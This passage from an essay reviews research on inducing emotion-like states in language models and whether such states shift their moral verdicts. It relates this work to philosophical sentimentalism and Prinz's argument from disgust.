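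Keeping the emotion the same and changing its object can reveal such inferences. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* did this with patients who have a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. Some patients were anxious about a rupture and others about the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened 85% of its replies with empathy when the patient feared a rupture and 40% when the patient feared the treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, with 28% for a rupture and 48% for the treatment. If the models had reacted only to anxious wording, the rates should have been about the same for both fears, so the models were probably responding to what the patient feared. These figures describe only the manner of the replies, but the same design could test moral verdicts. For example, the buyer of the puppy could feel remorse about the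 purchase in one version and about missing a friend's birthday in another.

Telling the model where a feeling came from would be less informative, because the shift could disappear whether it came from inference or from a mood-like state. People stop using a bad mood as evidence once they attribute it to the rain, and a mood-like state in a model might also lose its influence when the prompt names the source.

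Researchers could test whether the model is continuing the narrator's voice by asking it three questions after the fridge story: how the narrator would rate the congressman, how a stranger who never read the story would rate him, and how the model rates him. If the model is speaking as the narrator, its own rating should be close to the narrator's, and the stranger's rating should be the same as it is without the story. If the emotional words or the added text cause the effect instead, all three ratings would probably shift.

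Chat training may weaken the narrator's influence. Sofroniew and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that this training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. A model with a settled character of its own should be less likely to adopt the narrator's, so the same model's judgments should shift more before chat training.

Tak and colleagues compare their two ways of inducing an emotion to two views of how people understand other minds. Prompting, which has the model reason about what a frightened person should do, resembles applying a theory of how feelings work, while steering is closer to simulating the other person's state and seeing what follows.

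### A state that works like a mood

A person's mood affects many judgments at once, including some unrelated to its cause. Tak and colleagues found such effects in several tasks, but not all. Qwen3-4B rejected more unfair offers in a bargaining game when sadness or disgust was induced, and it gave away more of its own money when sadness was induced. Both results match findings in people. But anger and sadness had no clear effect on the model's use of stereotypes, although anger increases stereotyping in people.

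The matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose each task for its published human result, which the model might have learned about. The evidence would be more convincing if a steered model shifted on tasks where psychologists had never tested the emotion, and people then shifted in the same way when tested.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence what the model does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that this is not enough to match emotion in animals, which reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. According to the paper, Claude's representations change its output without such a reorganisation. Researchers could look for a similar reorganisation in a model by measuring whether induced fear changes how long it reasons, which details it uses and whether it abandons one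 goal for another.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that steering alone cannot settle whether a model has emotional states of its own. A model needs some representation of fear to predict what frightened characters will say. Strengthening that representation will change the output even if the fear belongs to a character rather than to the model. Better evidence would be a state that changes with the system's own history and circumstances, and that the emotion concepts in its training text cannot fully explain.

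A moral verdict requires less than that. Even if the state only represents somebody's disgust, it is mood-like in the relevant sense if it carries over from the fridge to the judgment of the congressman. Applying Berg and Kaiser's fixed-text method to a moral question could show whether it does. Their results for imaginary places already count against voice as the only explanation, because steering also changed the model's predictions about a person who had visited neither place.

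### The effect of any added text

The distracting passages in these experiments can be much longer than the cases the model judges. Shaw and colleagues' passages averaged 941 characters, about sixteen times the average of 57 for the descriptions of conduct in their second task. The Reddit posts in their third task averaged 2,158 characters, and the effects there were less consistent.

Much smaller changes can affect a model's answers. Lin mentions moral judgments that changed when researchers replaced the label "Case 1" with "(A)". On one test of whether models understand false beliefs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it.

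Adding text, whatever its emotional content, is a good explanation for the bias results, where plain facts had as large an effect as anxious passages, and for most of the drop in Llama's rule-following score. It does not explain why Gemma and Qwen condemned other people's conduct more after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones of a similar kind. To measure how much of the effect comes from added text, researchers could vary the length of the neutral text and shuffle the sentences of the emotional passage. If only the amount of text matters, a longer neutral passage should produce a larger shift, and the order of the sentences should make no difference.

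### What disgust could show about moral judgment

Philosophers known as sentimentalists hold that moral judgments depend on emotion. Jesse Prinz defends a strong version. On his view, to judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it, which means a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as anger, disgust or guilt about it. He cites the disgust experiments as part of the evidence. The argument from them can be set out in four steps:

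1. Disgust from an unrelated source makes people judge acts more harshly.
2. A bad smell is no reason to think worse of bribery, so the disgust must change the judgment directly.
3. The best explanation of this direct influence is that emotion is part of what a moral judgment is.
4. Therefore, emotions help to constitute moral judgments.

After the replications, little support remains for the first premise, and May argues that even the positive results show people rating acts slightly more harshly, not changing their verdicts. One objection to the second premise is that people may use their disgust as evidence, as affect-as-information holds. They would then be reasoning from the feeling, even if badly. The third premise does not follow from the fact that feelings influence judgment, because an influence need not be a component. Tiredness, for example, changes people's answers to sums without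 being part of arithmetic.

Models give another reason to doubt the third premise. Tak and colleagues' main model also gave harsher verdicts with induced disgust, and nobody knows whether it feels anything. If this pattern were enough to show that emotion is part of the judgment, it would show this for the model too. A sentimentalist could accept that and say the model has emotions, but would need separate evidence for them. If the model feels nothing, harsher verdicts after disgust can occur without any feeling, and the same pattern in people is weaker evidence that their judgments consist partly of feelings.

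How much weaker depends on whether people and models produce the pattern in the same way. Somebody in a room that smells of fart spray has not read a passage about the smell, so associations between written words are less likely to explain that person's verdict than a model's. The model's behavior shows that the pattern does not require feeling, but feeling may still play a part when people produce it.

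Sentimentalists can reply that the model copies traces of human feeling, because it learned from condemnations written by people who were disgusted. Saim and Jiang offer a similar account of their own results, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* describes how a model could inherit the relations between human emotions without having emotions itself. The paper also cites Boisseau's argument that a language model is a device people use to make imitations, and that the model itself does not imitate anyone.

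This reply explains how the pattern could depend on feeling even if the model has none. But the training text also contains popular beliefs about emotion and psychologists' reports of disgust effects, including some that later failed to replicate. A model could reproduce the pattern from these beliefs and reports even if disgust had never changed anyone's verdict. People also call an act disgusting after they have decided that it is wrong, so the link between the words "disgusting" and "wrong" doesn't show whether the disgust or the verdict came first.

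Sentimentalists can also reply that the model predicts people's moral verdicts without making moral judgments of its own. It predicts that people would call bribery wrong, but it does not disapprove of bribery or anything else. On this view, the model is not a counterexample to the claim that emotion is part of moral judgment, because it makes no moral judgments.

Liga and colleagues compared phrases such as "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" with the same phrase about "your own seatbelt". In 11 of 28 combinations of model and wording, the models judged harm to others more strongly than harm to oneself, and they never judged it less strongly. The models are therefore sensitive to a morally relevant distinction, though a system that was good at predicting human verdicts would be too. Liga and colleagues do not take a side on how people make moral judgments.

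This second reply risks assuming its conclusion. If a verdict counts as a moral judgment only when the judge feels something, no experiment on models could count against sentimentalism, but then the disgust experiments are no longer needed to support it. A sentimentalist needs an independent reason to deny that the model makes moral judgments, for instance that a sincere moral judgment motivates people to act. Prinz also relies on evidence that the experiments on models don't affect, such as research on psychopaths, who lack some normal emotions and seem to have trouble with moral concepts.
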